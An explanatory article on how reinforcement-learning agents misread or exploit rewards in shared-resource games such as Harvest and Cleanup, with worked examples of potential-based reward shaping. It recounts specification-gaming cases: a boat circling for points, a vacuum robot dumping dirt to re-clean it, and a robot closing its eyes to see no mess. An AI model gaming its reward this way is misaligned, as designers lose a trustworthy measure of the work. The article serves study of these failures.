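# How learned agents exploit or misread rewards in shared-resource tasks

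## Collection and cleanup tasks, and how a reward can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Since 2017, researchers, many of them at Google's DeepMind laboratory, have used a small family of simulated worlds to study what happens when several agents learn together while sharing a resource. In some of these worlds, the agents pick apples that grow back. In another, apples grow only while an agent keeps a river clean. A person watching would call a steady harvest a good result, but the trained agents often strip the trees, shoot one another, or wait for another agent to clean the river while no apples grow.

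An agent's reward is the number used to train it. When agents strip the trees bare, the designer may have chosen the wrong reward, the rewards may be as intended but the agents' interests conflict, or an agent may have learned the wrong lesson from a sound reward. Each case needs a different remedy.

### Learning from reward

At every step, an agent gets an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), the agents move on a grid of squares. Each agent sees a window of coloured pixels that reaches 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It can take eight actions: step in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam. Its reward is 1 when it collects an apple and 0 otherwise.

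An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In the 2017 experiments, the agent chooses every action at random when training starts. The share of random actions then falls steadily to one in ten as the agent relies more on its own estimates of which action will bring the most reward.

An episode is one run of the game from reset to reset, typically 1,000 steps in these worlds. The sum of an agent's rewards over an episode is its return. During training, later rewards usually count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent learns to maximise the expected value of the discounted sum

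$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

Leibo and colleagues set the discount factor γ at 0.99, which still makes an agent impatient. An apple 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 0.01. The agent's discounted return at the start of an episode therefore depends very little on whether the trees still bear fruit halfway through.

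With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game. The world has a state, each agent sees part of it, and all of them act at once. Their joint action determines the next state, with some chance involved. Agent *i* receives its own reward, which depends on what every agent does. For example, if a rival reaches the apple first, the slower agent gets nothing. Each agent in the early experiments learns independently and treats the others as part of the environment. Since the others are learning too, that environment keeps changing, and a policy that earned well earlier in training may earn badly now. Leibo and colleagues describe this independence as a form of bounded rationality, because no agent reasons about what another is learning. Words like "selfish" and "aggressive" in this literature therefore describe what a policy does to others and don't imply a plan or ill will.

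### Gathering, Harvest and Cleanup

Gathering is the simplest of the three standard games. Two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and a picked apple reappears after a fixed number of steps. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival for a set period. A hit doesn't change either agent's reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. Leibo and colleagues varied both timers to make apples scarce or plentiful and removals long or short. Agents cannot over-pick, because apples reappear after the same delay however many are gone. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), a study in which language models write the agents' programs, fixes both timers at 25 steps and puts ten agents on a map with about 120 apple spots.

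Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made regrowth depend on nearby apples instead of a timer. In their commons game, which later work mostly calls Harvest, an apple is more likely to reappear on an empty spot when more apples remain within two squares of it. If none remain, the chance is zero, and the patch stays bare until the episode ends. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, kept this rule but changed the regrowth probabilities. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which presents a large collection of multi-agent test games, lowered them again. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the same low probabilities in *SocialJax*, a suite of faster re-implementations.

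| Apples within two squares | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

These are chances per step, so the average wait is the inverse. An empty spot beside a single surviving apple refills after 100 steps on average in the 2017 game and 200 in the 2018 one. A thinned patch hardly recovers in the recent versions, where the average wait is 1,000 steps, as long as an episode of the original game.

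Eating the last apple in a patch stops the patch from regrowing. Perolat and colleagues argue that a lone agent which exhausts its own supply could always do better by picking more sustainably. Among several agents the reasoning reverses because, as the Melting Pot study points out, an agent that spares the last apple risks losing it to another. A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a patch has one apple left and two empty spots beside it, with the 2017 growth rates and a discount factor of 0.99. Eating the apple brings a reward of 1. Sparing it lets the two spots yield about 0.02 apples per step between them, which is worth about 2 after discounting, so a lone agent should wait. Now suppose the same agent, with the same reward, faces a rival that has a one-in-ten chance, at each step, of taking the spared apple. The value of waiting drops to about 0.16, and eating at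 once is better by a factor of six.

In Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, agents have to work to keep the shared resource growing, not just limit how much they take. Five agents share a field of apple trees and a separate river. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the water. No apples grow at that level, which Hughes and colleagues call saturation. Every episode starts at saturation, so no agent can collect apples until at least one has cleaned the river. Agents remove waste with a cleaning beam. Using it brings no reward or penalty, and its only drawback is that it takes time away from collecting apples.

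Hughes and colleagues describe apple growth in Cleanup inconsistently. In their main text, the growth rate falls linearly as waste builds up. In their appendix, the probability of an apple appearing is 0.125x, where x is the saturation of the river. Taken literally, this formula makes apples grow fastest in the dirtiest water, which contradicts the main text and also the next sentence of the appendix, where some cleaning is necessary before any agent can earn a reward. The obvious correction is 0.125(1 − x), with x running from 0 for a clean river to 1 for a saturated one, though the paper does not give it.

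Guo and colleagues have a similar slip. They set the growth probability at

$$P = \alpha\cdot\min\left(\max\left(\frac{f-\theta_d}{\theta_r-\theta_d},\,0\right),\,1\right),$$

where f is the polluted share of the river, α the maximum growth rate, θ_d a "depletion threshold" and θ_r a "restoration threshold". They describe θ_d as the lower end of the pollution range and θ_r as the upper end, and that again rewards dirt. With the two the other way round, say θ_d = 0.4 and θ_r = 0, the formula gives full growth in a clean river and none at 40% pollution, as their own description of the game requires. This matters to anyone who rebuilds the game from the page. In a world built to the letter, the harvest would be best with nobody cleaning, and there would be no dilemma left to study.

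The versions differ in other ways that make their scores hard to compare. Guo and colleagues keep the river clean for the first 50 steps, so their agents can eat before any of them cleans. In the 2017 commons game, a hit from the beam that agents fire at each other removes the target for 25 steps but deducts no reward from either agent. In the 2018 Harvest and Cleanup, the target loses 50 and the shooter loses 1, a miss deducts nothing, and everyone stays in play. In Gallego's 2026 Cleanup, the target loses 50 and is removed for 25 steps, and the shooter loses 1 for every shot, hit or miss. Agents also lose 1 each time they use the cleaning beam, so a full-time cleaner ends the episode with a negative score instead of the zero it would get in the 2018 game.

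### Four measures of a group

An agent's own return is a poor measure of how the group is doing. Perolat and colleagues found that agents can get better at picking during training while the group's harvest shrinks. They proposed four social outcome metrics, which most later work has kept. In these metrics, $R^i$ is the return of agent *i*, N is the number of agents and T is the number of steps in the episode.

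Efficiency is the group's total reward per step:

$$U=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}R^i}{T}\right].$$

The 2017 and 2018 papers both describe this as an average over players, but the formula divides by the number of steps, not the number of players. In games with fines, it also combines apples eaten with penalties from fines. One successful fine in the 2018 version lowers the total by 51, as much as leaving 51 apples uneaten, so Hughes and colleagues plot apples eaten as a separate curve.

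Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

$$E=1-\frac{1}{N\,R_{\text{total}}}\sum_{i<j}\left|R^i-R^j\right|,$$

where the sum takes each pair of agents once and $R_{\text{total}}$ is the group's combined return. Equality is 1 when all returns are the same and 1/N when one agent takes everything. Once fines or cleaning costs push some returns below zero, the scale breaks down: two agents with returns of 10 and −8 have an equality of −3.5.

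Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}t^i\right],\qquad t^i=\mathbb{E}\left[t\mid r^i_t>0\right].$$

A group that picks steadily through 1,000 steps scores about 500, and one that strips the orchard evenly over the first 200 scores about 100. The measure doesn't account for how many apples an agent eats, so an agent that eats a single apple at step 900 contributes 900 to the average. The formula is undefined for an agent that never eats, such as a full-time cleaner.

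Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step:

$$P=N-\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[k^1+\dots+k^N\right],$$

where $k^i$ is the number of steps that agent *i* spends out of the game. Five agents who suffer four removals of 25 steps in a 1,000-step episode score 4.9 out of 5. The measure only makes sense where the beam removes people. Hughes and colleagues, whose beam fines instead, drop it and use the letter P for something unrelated, the number of waste cells the group has cleaned.

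### Social dilemmas and free-riding

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. For two players, Leibo and colleagues start from the usual game-theory conditions. Mutual cooperation must be better for both players than mutual defection, and better for each than cooperating while the other defects. Greed, fear or both must also tempt the players to defect. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator brings more reward than cooperating with one, and fear means that defecting protects an agent against a defector. Leibo and colleagues extended these conditions from single actions to whole policies, because in a grid world it takes a few hundred steps to see whether an agent is sharing the apples or hunting its rival.

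Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to N players by comparing the average return of cooperators with that of defectors as the number of cooperators changes. To check that their games met the definition, they stopped some agents in Harvest from picking in thin patches. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success. They then trained all the agents and compared the returns, and both games met the definition. This is good evidence about the policies they trained, but rather weaker evidence about other policies that could be called cooperative.

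Harvest and Cleanup pose different kinds of dilemma. The apples in Harvest are a common-pool resource, which is open to everyone and shrinks with each use, so agents cooperate by holding back. The clean river in Cleanup is a public good, which benefits everyone but which somebody must work to provide. The typical failure in Cleanup is free-riding, or benefiting from other agents' work without contributing.

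### The five-agent orchard

A toy version of Cleanup makes the incentives easy to calculate. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published environment. Five agents each choose one job for a whole episode, cleaning or picking. If c of them clean, enough apples grow for 80c to be picked, but each picker can gather at most 40. The group therefore picks

$$\min\big(80c,\;40(5-c)\big)$$

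apples. The pickers share them equally and the cleaners get none.

| Cleaners (c) | Apples available | Most the pickers can gather | Group total | Each picker gets | A cleaner's gain from switching to picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 80 | 160 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 160 | 120 | 120 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 240 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 320 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 400 | 0 | 0 | – | 40 |

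The group does best with two cleaners, when the three pickers collect 120 apples, or 40 each, and the cleaners get none. If one cleaner switches to picking, the total falls by 40 to 80, and each of the four pickers gets 20. The agent that switched gains 20 apples, while the three original pickers lose 20 each.

The number of cleaners can stop falling at one. That last cleaner gets nothing whether it cleans or picks, so it has no reason to prefer either. If it stops cleaning too, the orchard produces no apples. Agents that each pursue their own return can therefore settle at 80 apples or at 0, but never at 120. Equality doesn't identify the best arrangement either, since it is higher with one cleaner (0.8) than with two (0.6) because fewer agents get nothing.

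Gallego reports that total reward also peaks at an intermediate number of cleaners in his version of Cleanup, because too little cleaning limits apple growth and too much wastes labour. An agent in Cleanup can clean for a while and then eat, but in the orchard it keeps one job for the whole episode, so five cleaners harvest nothing, just as five pickers do. Full cooperation therefore requires taking turns. If two agents clean in each of five episodes and each agent cleans twice, each averages 24 apples an episode, compared with 0 when all of them pick.

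### Three faults that look alike

Suppose five trained agents in an orchard harvest no apples. One possible explanation is that the reward was wrong. A designer who wants apples might give a point for each use of the cleaning beam, because cleaning the river helps apples grow. All five agents then clean from the first step to the last, and the trees fill with apples that nobody picks. The points for cleaning are a proxy reward, which means they stand in for what the designer wants, and agents can earn them without producing it.

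In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe this behavior, also known as reward hacking, as scoring well on the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their opening example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it simply turned the block upside down. They blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, and add that a better algorithm can make the problem worse because it will find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. A reasonable way to measure behavior can also be unsafe as a reward. Guo and colleagues count cleaned river tiles to measure how cooperative their Cleanup agents are, but rewarding agents for that count would make cleaning worthwhile even if no agent ever ate.

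A conflict of interests can also leave the orchard empty. Each agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it eats, as the designer intended, and no agent exploits a loophole, yet the number of cleaners falls from two to none by the steps in the table. One way to recognise this fault is to test an agent alone. Perolat and colleagues showed that a lone agent in Harvest with the same reward learns to pick sustainably, so the reward by itself does not cause agents to strip the orchard. By contrast, an agent rewarded for firing the cleaning beam would keep firing it even when alone.

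Whether such a conflict is itself a badly specified reward is open to argument. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to cover the training environment and any extra rewards as well as the main one. On that view, a designer who wanted the largest total harvest but rewarded each agent for its own apples has used individual apples as a proxy for the group's, and agents free-ride because the two differ. Guo and colleagues train agents in the same games under either individual or common reward, which shows that the scheme is the designer's choice. The 2017 researchers, however, wanted to see what self-interested learners would do to one another, not to maximise a harvest, so rewarding each agent for its own apples was correct for their purpose. Whether the resulting behaviour counts as a fault in the reward therefore depends on the designer's aim.

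The remaining explanation is that the reward was right and an agent misread it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with a correct reward learns a goal that fits the training situations but fails in new ones. The two versions of Cleanup suggest how it could happen. An agent trained on the 2018 rules has only seen episodes that begin with a dirty river. It might learn "clean when the river is dirty" or merely "clean first", and its training would give it no way to distinguish the two. In the 2025 version, where the water starts clean, an agent that had learned "clean first" would try to clean the water while ripe apples were available. It would earn less than it could, unlike an agent that games its reward. It could also do better at once by changing only its own behaviour, which a free-rider's victim cannot do.

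Real cases are seldom this clear, partly because a simple failure to learn can look like any of the three. Hughes and colleagues stress the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which agent's action caused a reward. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets its point immediately. If it experiences the consequence at all, it does so hundreds of steps later, when the map is slightly emptier and four other agents have also been picking. It may keep stripping patches because that earns more reward, or because it has never learned that doing so leaves fewer apples later.

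## Rewards that pay for activity instead of results (1990s to 2016)

A wrong reward is the easiest of these faults to demonstrate, and the standard example is also about cleaning. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) discuss how to score a robot that vacuums a dirty floor. The owner wants to know how clean the floor is, but weighing the dirt is easier, so one plausible score is the amount of dirt the robot cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they warn that a clever robot would then bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up to score well.

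In later teaching material, the robot instead dumps dirt and cleans it up again, repeatedly. This version appears in slides from a University of Washington course and in Arundel Notes' *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a reader's summary of a later edition of the textbook. A rule against emptying the dust bag indoors would stop this robot, but not the one that carries dirt in from the garden. The summary also records the textbook's general advice to base the measure on what one wants achieved in the environment, not on how one thinks the agent should behave.

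### Cases from simulations

The vacuum cleaner was a thought experiment, but a related behaviour evolved in PolyWorld, an artificial-life simulation that Larry Yaeger built in the early 1990s. Its organisms had small neural networks for brains, and they could eat, mate and fight. When one died, its body became food. In early versions, parents gave up no energy when they had offspring, so each birth added energy to the world. Yaeger saw populations of what he called "indolent cannibals", which stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with them, killed them and ate them.

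The rules allowed the organisms to breed their own food supply, but Yaeger concluded that the main benefit of staying put was a ready supply of mates, because the cannibals still evolved when he removed the food that dead bodies left behind. Yet when he made parents supply their offspring's energy, the behaviour became occasional and appeared only near the corners of the world. Free energy at birth may also have helped the living, since a well-stocked newborn could mate before it had found any food, which would explain both findings. PolyWorld is therefore a better example of organisms exploiting an accounting error than of organisms farming their offspring for food. Yaeger's monitoring tools also plotted food energy entering the world against food energy leaving it, which can reveal this kind of error without anyone watching the organisms.

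OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a much clearer case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

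The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets. It steered the boat in a large circle and timed its turns to hit each target just as it reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. The agent was trained on this score and earned more than any boat could by completing the course normally, which rules out a failure to learn.

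Earlier that year, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a fictional office-cleaning robot that could cheat in several ways. If rewarded for cleaning up messes, it may make messes to clean. If rewarded for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If rewarded for how much bleach it uses, which normally tracks how much it cleans, it can pour the bleach down the drain. They argue that such cases have general causes, such as an agent's imperfect view of the world, and aren't just mistakes by individual designers.

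### A reward that pays on every lap

The vacuum cleaner, the boat and the robot that makes messes can all repeat a series of steps that returns the world to an earlier state and earns a positive total reward each time. Nothing uses up this reward, so the agent can continue until the episode ends.

Discounting doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a loop takes ten steps and pays 1 at the end of each lap. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth

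$$\frac{0.99^{10}}{1-0.99^{10}}\approx 9.5.$$

The agent does better by circling unless finishing the real task earns a larger reward, after discounting for the time it takes to get there.

Designers often create such loops while trying to help the agent learn. Some tasks reward an agent only at the end, and an agent acting at random may never get that far. The designer therefore adds a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides learning towards the real task. Randløv and Alstrøm did this in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same risk for a robot footballer rewarded for reaching the ball, because the rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

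Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, reduces the bicycle problem to a line of positions. Each move loses 1, and the final step to the goal earns a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 instead of losing 2. After a little over 200 moves back and forth, the agent has earned more than it would have by going straight to the goal.

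A repeating reward isn't wrong in itself. An agent that circles an orchard, picking apples as they grow back, collects reward in much the same way as the boat in the lagoon, but the designer wants more apples each time. The problem arises when the reward is for an activity that matters only for its result, such as removing dirt or hitting targets on the way to a finish line.

Amodei and colleagues consider capping the reward, and note that the cap may have to apply to the total rather than to each step. An agent that repeats a loop earns only a modest reward per lap, so a per-step cap may never take effect. They also point out that no cap stops the robot from closing its eyes.

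### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known shaping "bugs" to one property of the extra reward and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can be any rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

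$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

With no discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is just the change in potential. Over a path through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the changes add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. On a loop, the last state is the same as the first, so the total is zero.

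In the bicycle example, Klassen makes the potential rise by 3 with each position towards the goal. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4 because the agent gives up the 3 it gained earlier. The round trip loses 2, as it did without any bonus.

The same calculation works for the vacuum cleaner, using invented numbers. Suppose the floor starts with 10 units of dirt and the robot can remove or dump one unit a minute during a 480-minute shift. The owner wants a clean floor, so the ordinary reward is 1 for each minute that ends with no dirt on the floor. To speed up learning, the owner adds either a plain bonus of 3 for each unit removed or a potential-based reward with $\Phi=-3\times(\text{units of dirt on the floor})$. The potential is zero once the shift ends.

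| Behaviour | Ordinary reward | With the plain bonus | With the potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor, then stop | 471 | 501 | 501 |
| Clean the floor, then dump and re-clean one unit until the shift ends | 236 | 971 | 266 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 30 |

With the plain bonus, the dumping robot removes 245 units and scores nearly twice as much as the honest robot. The potential-based reward gives 3 for removing a unit and subtracts 3 for dumping one, so dumping gains nothing. It also prevents Russell and Norvig's original trick, since bringing in a load of dirt loses as much reward as cleaning it up gains. The idle robot's 30 is added when the shift ends and the potential returns to zero. Every behaviour receives the same 30 in total, so the gaps between their scores are the same as under the ordinary reward.

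The University of Washington slides include the question of whether to add a large penalty for dumping dirt. In this example, a penalty of 1 would be too small because each round of dumping and cleaning would still earn a net bonus of 2 and lose one clean minute. A penalty far above 3 would stop the loop but could also discourage useful work, such as shaking out a rug to clean it properly.

*The Vacuum World*, a program also from the University of Washington, awards 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, which it measures by counting the pieces inside the robot. A piece put back on the floor would drop out of the count, so the robot would gain nothing by dumping dirt and vacuuming it up again. Fetching more dirt from outside would still pay off, because the score measures how much dirt the robot holds rather than how clean the floor is.

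### What the theorem guarantees

With a discount factor below 1, the sum of the extra rewards over a long run is still simple:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

As long as the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero. At a discount factor of 0.99, it is less than a ten-thousandth of the final potential after 1,000 steps. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Writing $V^{\pi}$ for the value of a policy π under the ordinary reward and $V'^{\pi}$ for its value with shaping, we get

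$$V'^{\pi}(s)=V^{\pi}(s)-\Phi(s).$$

Shaping raises or lowers the value of every policy by the same amount without changing their ranking, so the same policies are optimal with or without the extra reward. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, which matters more in practice because trained agents are seldom perfect. Without discounting, the proof requires that every episode eventually ends, whatever the agent does, and that the final state has zero potential.

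A loop earns exactly zero extra reward only when the discount factor γ is 1. When γ is 0.99, a vacuum cleaner that stands still on a floor with a potential of −30 collects 0.3 at every step. If it stands there forever, those rewards total 30 after discounting. A robot that cleans the floor also gets 30 from the extra reward, so standing still gains no advantage.

The theorem also has a converse. According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, any change to the reward that the theorem doesn't cover, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant or adding a constant, may produce a worse policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment. A plain bonus can therefore still be safe in some tasks. If the vacuum cleaner earned half a point per unit instead of 3, the honest robot would score 476 and the dumping robot 358.5, so the bonus would do no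 harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task, though a designer who relies on the details of one task has to get them right.

Even the best potential only helps an agent learn faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts with the potentials added to its estimates of each action's value. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates instead. For example, in a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, they used the negative of the distance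 to the goal divided by 0.8.

The guarantee also helps only if the ordinary reward captures the intended task. Krakovna and colleagues present the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. In OpenAI's account, however, the targets were the game's own scoring system, and there was no direct reward for progress around the course. A potential-based version would remove the benefit of staying in the lagoon, but the designer would still need to add a reward for finishing the race. OpenAI suggested other remedies, including training on human demonstrations, since most people playing the game would try to finish the course.

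### Shaping with several agents

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to several agents in 2011. With more than one learner, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so their result concerns Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. They proved that potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria, but it can change which one the agents reach.

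The first part follows from the single-agent argument. If the policies of all agents but one are fixed, the other agents are part of that agent's environment. Shaping then shifts the value of all its policies by the same amount, so its best response stays the same. Since this is true for each agent, the equilibria don't change. However, learning depends on the agents' initial estimates, and shaping acts like a change in those estimates. This affects what the agents try early on, and the other agents adapt to what they see.

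This limits what potential-based shaping can do for the five-agent orchard. If the agents played it step by step, a potential that rose as the river got cleaner might move them from no cleaners to one, since both outcomes are stable. It could never keep them at two cleaners, the best arrangement, because that isn't an equilibrium. Preserving the best policy is useful in a single-agent task, but a reward guaranteed to preserve the stable outcomes can't solve a social dilemma, because those outcomes are the problem.

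### A cleaning bonus in the orchard

A plain bonus can change the equilibria. Suppose each agent that cleans for an episode gets a bonus of b, in the same units as apples. A cleaner keeps cleaning if b is more than it would gain by switching to picking. That gain is 0 apples for a lone cleaner, 20 with two cleaners and 40 with three or more. A picker switches to cleaning if b is more than its share of the harvest.

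| Bonus b | Stable number of cleaners | Apples picked | Total reward, including bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 80 | 0 or 80 |
| 10 | 1 | 80 | 90 |
| 30 | 2 | 120 | 180 |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | 250 |

Any bonus between 0 and 20 gives the same outcome as a bonus of 10. It prevents the worst case, because when nobody cleans, an agent who picks gets nothing and would do better to clean and take the bonus. But it is too small to keep a second agent cleaning. Between 20 and 40, two agents clean, three pick, and the group gets the best harvest the orchard allows. Above 40, an agent always gets more from cleaning than from picking, so all five clean and collect the bonus, and nobody picks. At exactly 20 or 40, some agents are indifferent and more than one outcome is stable.

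The failure above 40 would be hard to spot from the rewards alone, because all four social outcome metrics would look healthy while the apples went unpicked. With a bonus of 50, total reward is higher than in any other row of the table, so efficiency looks excellent. Equality is a perfect 1 because all five agents earn the same. If the bonus arrives steadily through the episode, sustainability matches that of a steady harvest. Peace is also at its maximum because no agent is out of the game. A separate count of apples eaten, like the one in the 2018 Cleanup study, would reveal the problem.

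The safe range for the bonus also depends on how many apples the orchard yields. If a designer sets the bonus at 30 and a poor season then limits each picker to at most 25 apples, cleaning earns more reward than picking, whatever the other agents do. All five agents then clean, although the same bonus had produced the best outcome before the poor season. Any penalty for cleaning, like the one in Gallego's Cleanup, would have the opposite effect in the orchard, where the only stable result would be that no agent cleans and the agents gather 0 apples.

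A bonus for cleaning in the full Cleanup game resembles the vacuum cleaner's reward. The agents cannot dirty the river, but waste keeps appearing by itself, much as the targets in the lagoon did, so an agent can collect the bonus throughout an episode. The rate at which waste appears limits the total bonus.

Grupen added a bonus of this kind in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a doctoral thesis on how groups of learning agents behave. Agents received a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 0.01 for cleaning pollution. Grupen found that agents took much longer to learn to clean the river without the bonus. The thesis studied social behaviour after it had emerged, so it was reasonable to speed up the learning.

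The bonus was probably too small to make full-time cleaning more rewarding than picking. Under the 2018 rules, about 500 pieces of waste appear over 1,000 steps. At 0.01 each, removing them all would earn the whole group the equivalent of five apples, plus whatever it earned from the waste present at the start. More likely, the bonus eased the credit assignment problem by immediately rewarding an action whose benefit, more apples, comes later and goes partly to others. Grupen describes an effect on training time, which doesn't show whether such a bonus also changes how many agents clean once they have learned, or how many apples the group eats.

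## Agents paid for their own apples (2017)

The first experiments with these games rewarded agents only for collecting apples, with no cleaning bonus or other shaping reward. In 2017, DeepMind researchers published two studies of what agents learn from this reward when they share the trees and can shoot one another.

### Scarcity and shooting in Gathering

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps in Gathering. They varied how quickly apples reappeared and how long a "tagged" agent stayed out of the game. They measured aggression as the number of times agents fired per unit of time that both were in play.

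Agents fired most when apples were scarce and removals were long. The differences in firing rate between conditions appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the rate, it almost always increased it.

Leibo and colleagues call the length of a removal the "conflict cost". The target loses apples during the removal, and the shooter gains more the longer it lasts. Suppose the trees yield one apple every five steps and two agents share them equally. Removing the rival for 25 steps brings the shooter an extra 2.5 apples. If chasing and aiming take ten steps, the shooter misses one apple in that time and comes out 1.5 ahead. With a removal of only five steps, it would gain half an apple and still miss one. If apples grow back faster than an agent can pick them, the shooter gains nothing from a removal of any length.

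To find out what kind of dilemma this was, Leibo and colleagues took policies that had become peaceful in easy conditions and others that had become aggressive in harsh ones, played them against each other, and averaged the returns. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, in which both greed and fear favour defection. Greed favours it because an agent that removes a peaceful rival has all the apples to itself for a while. Fear favours it because an agent that never fires at an aggressive rival gets no time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents remove each other in turn and each get some.

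The agents' own settings also affected how often they fired. Agents with a higher discount factor, which makes them more patient, fired more, because a hit brings a reward only later, through apples eaten while the rival is away. Agents in Gathering cannot over-pick, so patience has no role in protecting the apples, as it usually does with a shared resource. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience improved agents' dodging more than their aim.

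Larger neural networks also made agents more aggressive. Hitting a moving target is harder to learn than collecting apples, which is almost the same task whether or not a rival is present. In a companion game called Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one of them catches it. Hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, and larger networks produced more cooperation. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so the payoffs alone would not predict this difference. Leibo and colleagues concluded that cooperation depends partly on how hard each behaviour is to learn.

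In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) compared the trained agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational, self-interested person of economic theory. The network result suggests some caution about that comparison. An agent with a small network may leave its rival alone because it has not learned to aim, even though shooting would earn it more. It may start shooting once it becomes more capable.

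### From plenty to bare trees

In Harvest, agents can destroy the supply of apples as well as fight over it. Perolat and colleagues first trained a lone agent on a map so small that even an agent moving at random sometimes ate every apple. The trained agent's return rose steadily, and it learned a nearly optimal route around the trees that kept the apples growing back.

They then trained groups on a much larger open map, where one agent could not eat all the apples but several together easily could. Training passed through three phases.

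In the first phase, which lasted until about episode 900, the agents began by wandering at random and eating any apples they found. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group's harvest was close to its eventual peak. The agents found no benefit in firing the beam and soon stopped using it. They also learned to head for the densest patches, and sustainability slowly fell.

Each agent then became so good at picking apples that the trees had no time to recover, and by about step 500 of an episode none were bearing fruit. At the low point of training, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had at the start, when they moved at random.

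The harvest began to recover at about episode 1500, when the agents started shooting one another. At first they fired when apples were very scarce and a hit could stop a rival from taking one. Later they fired even when more apples were available. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

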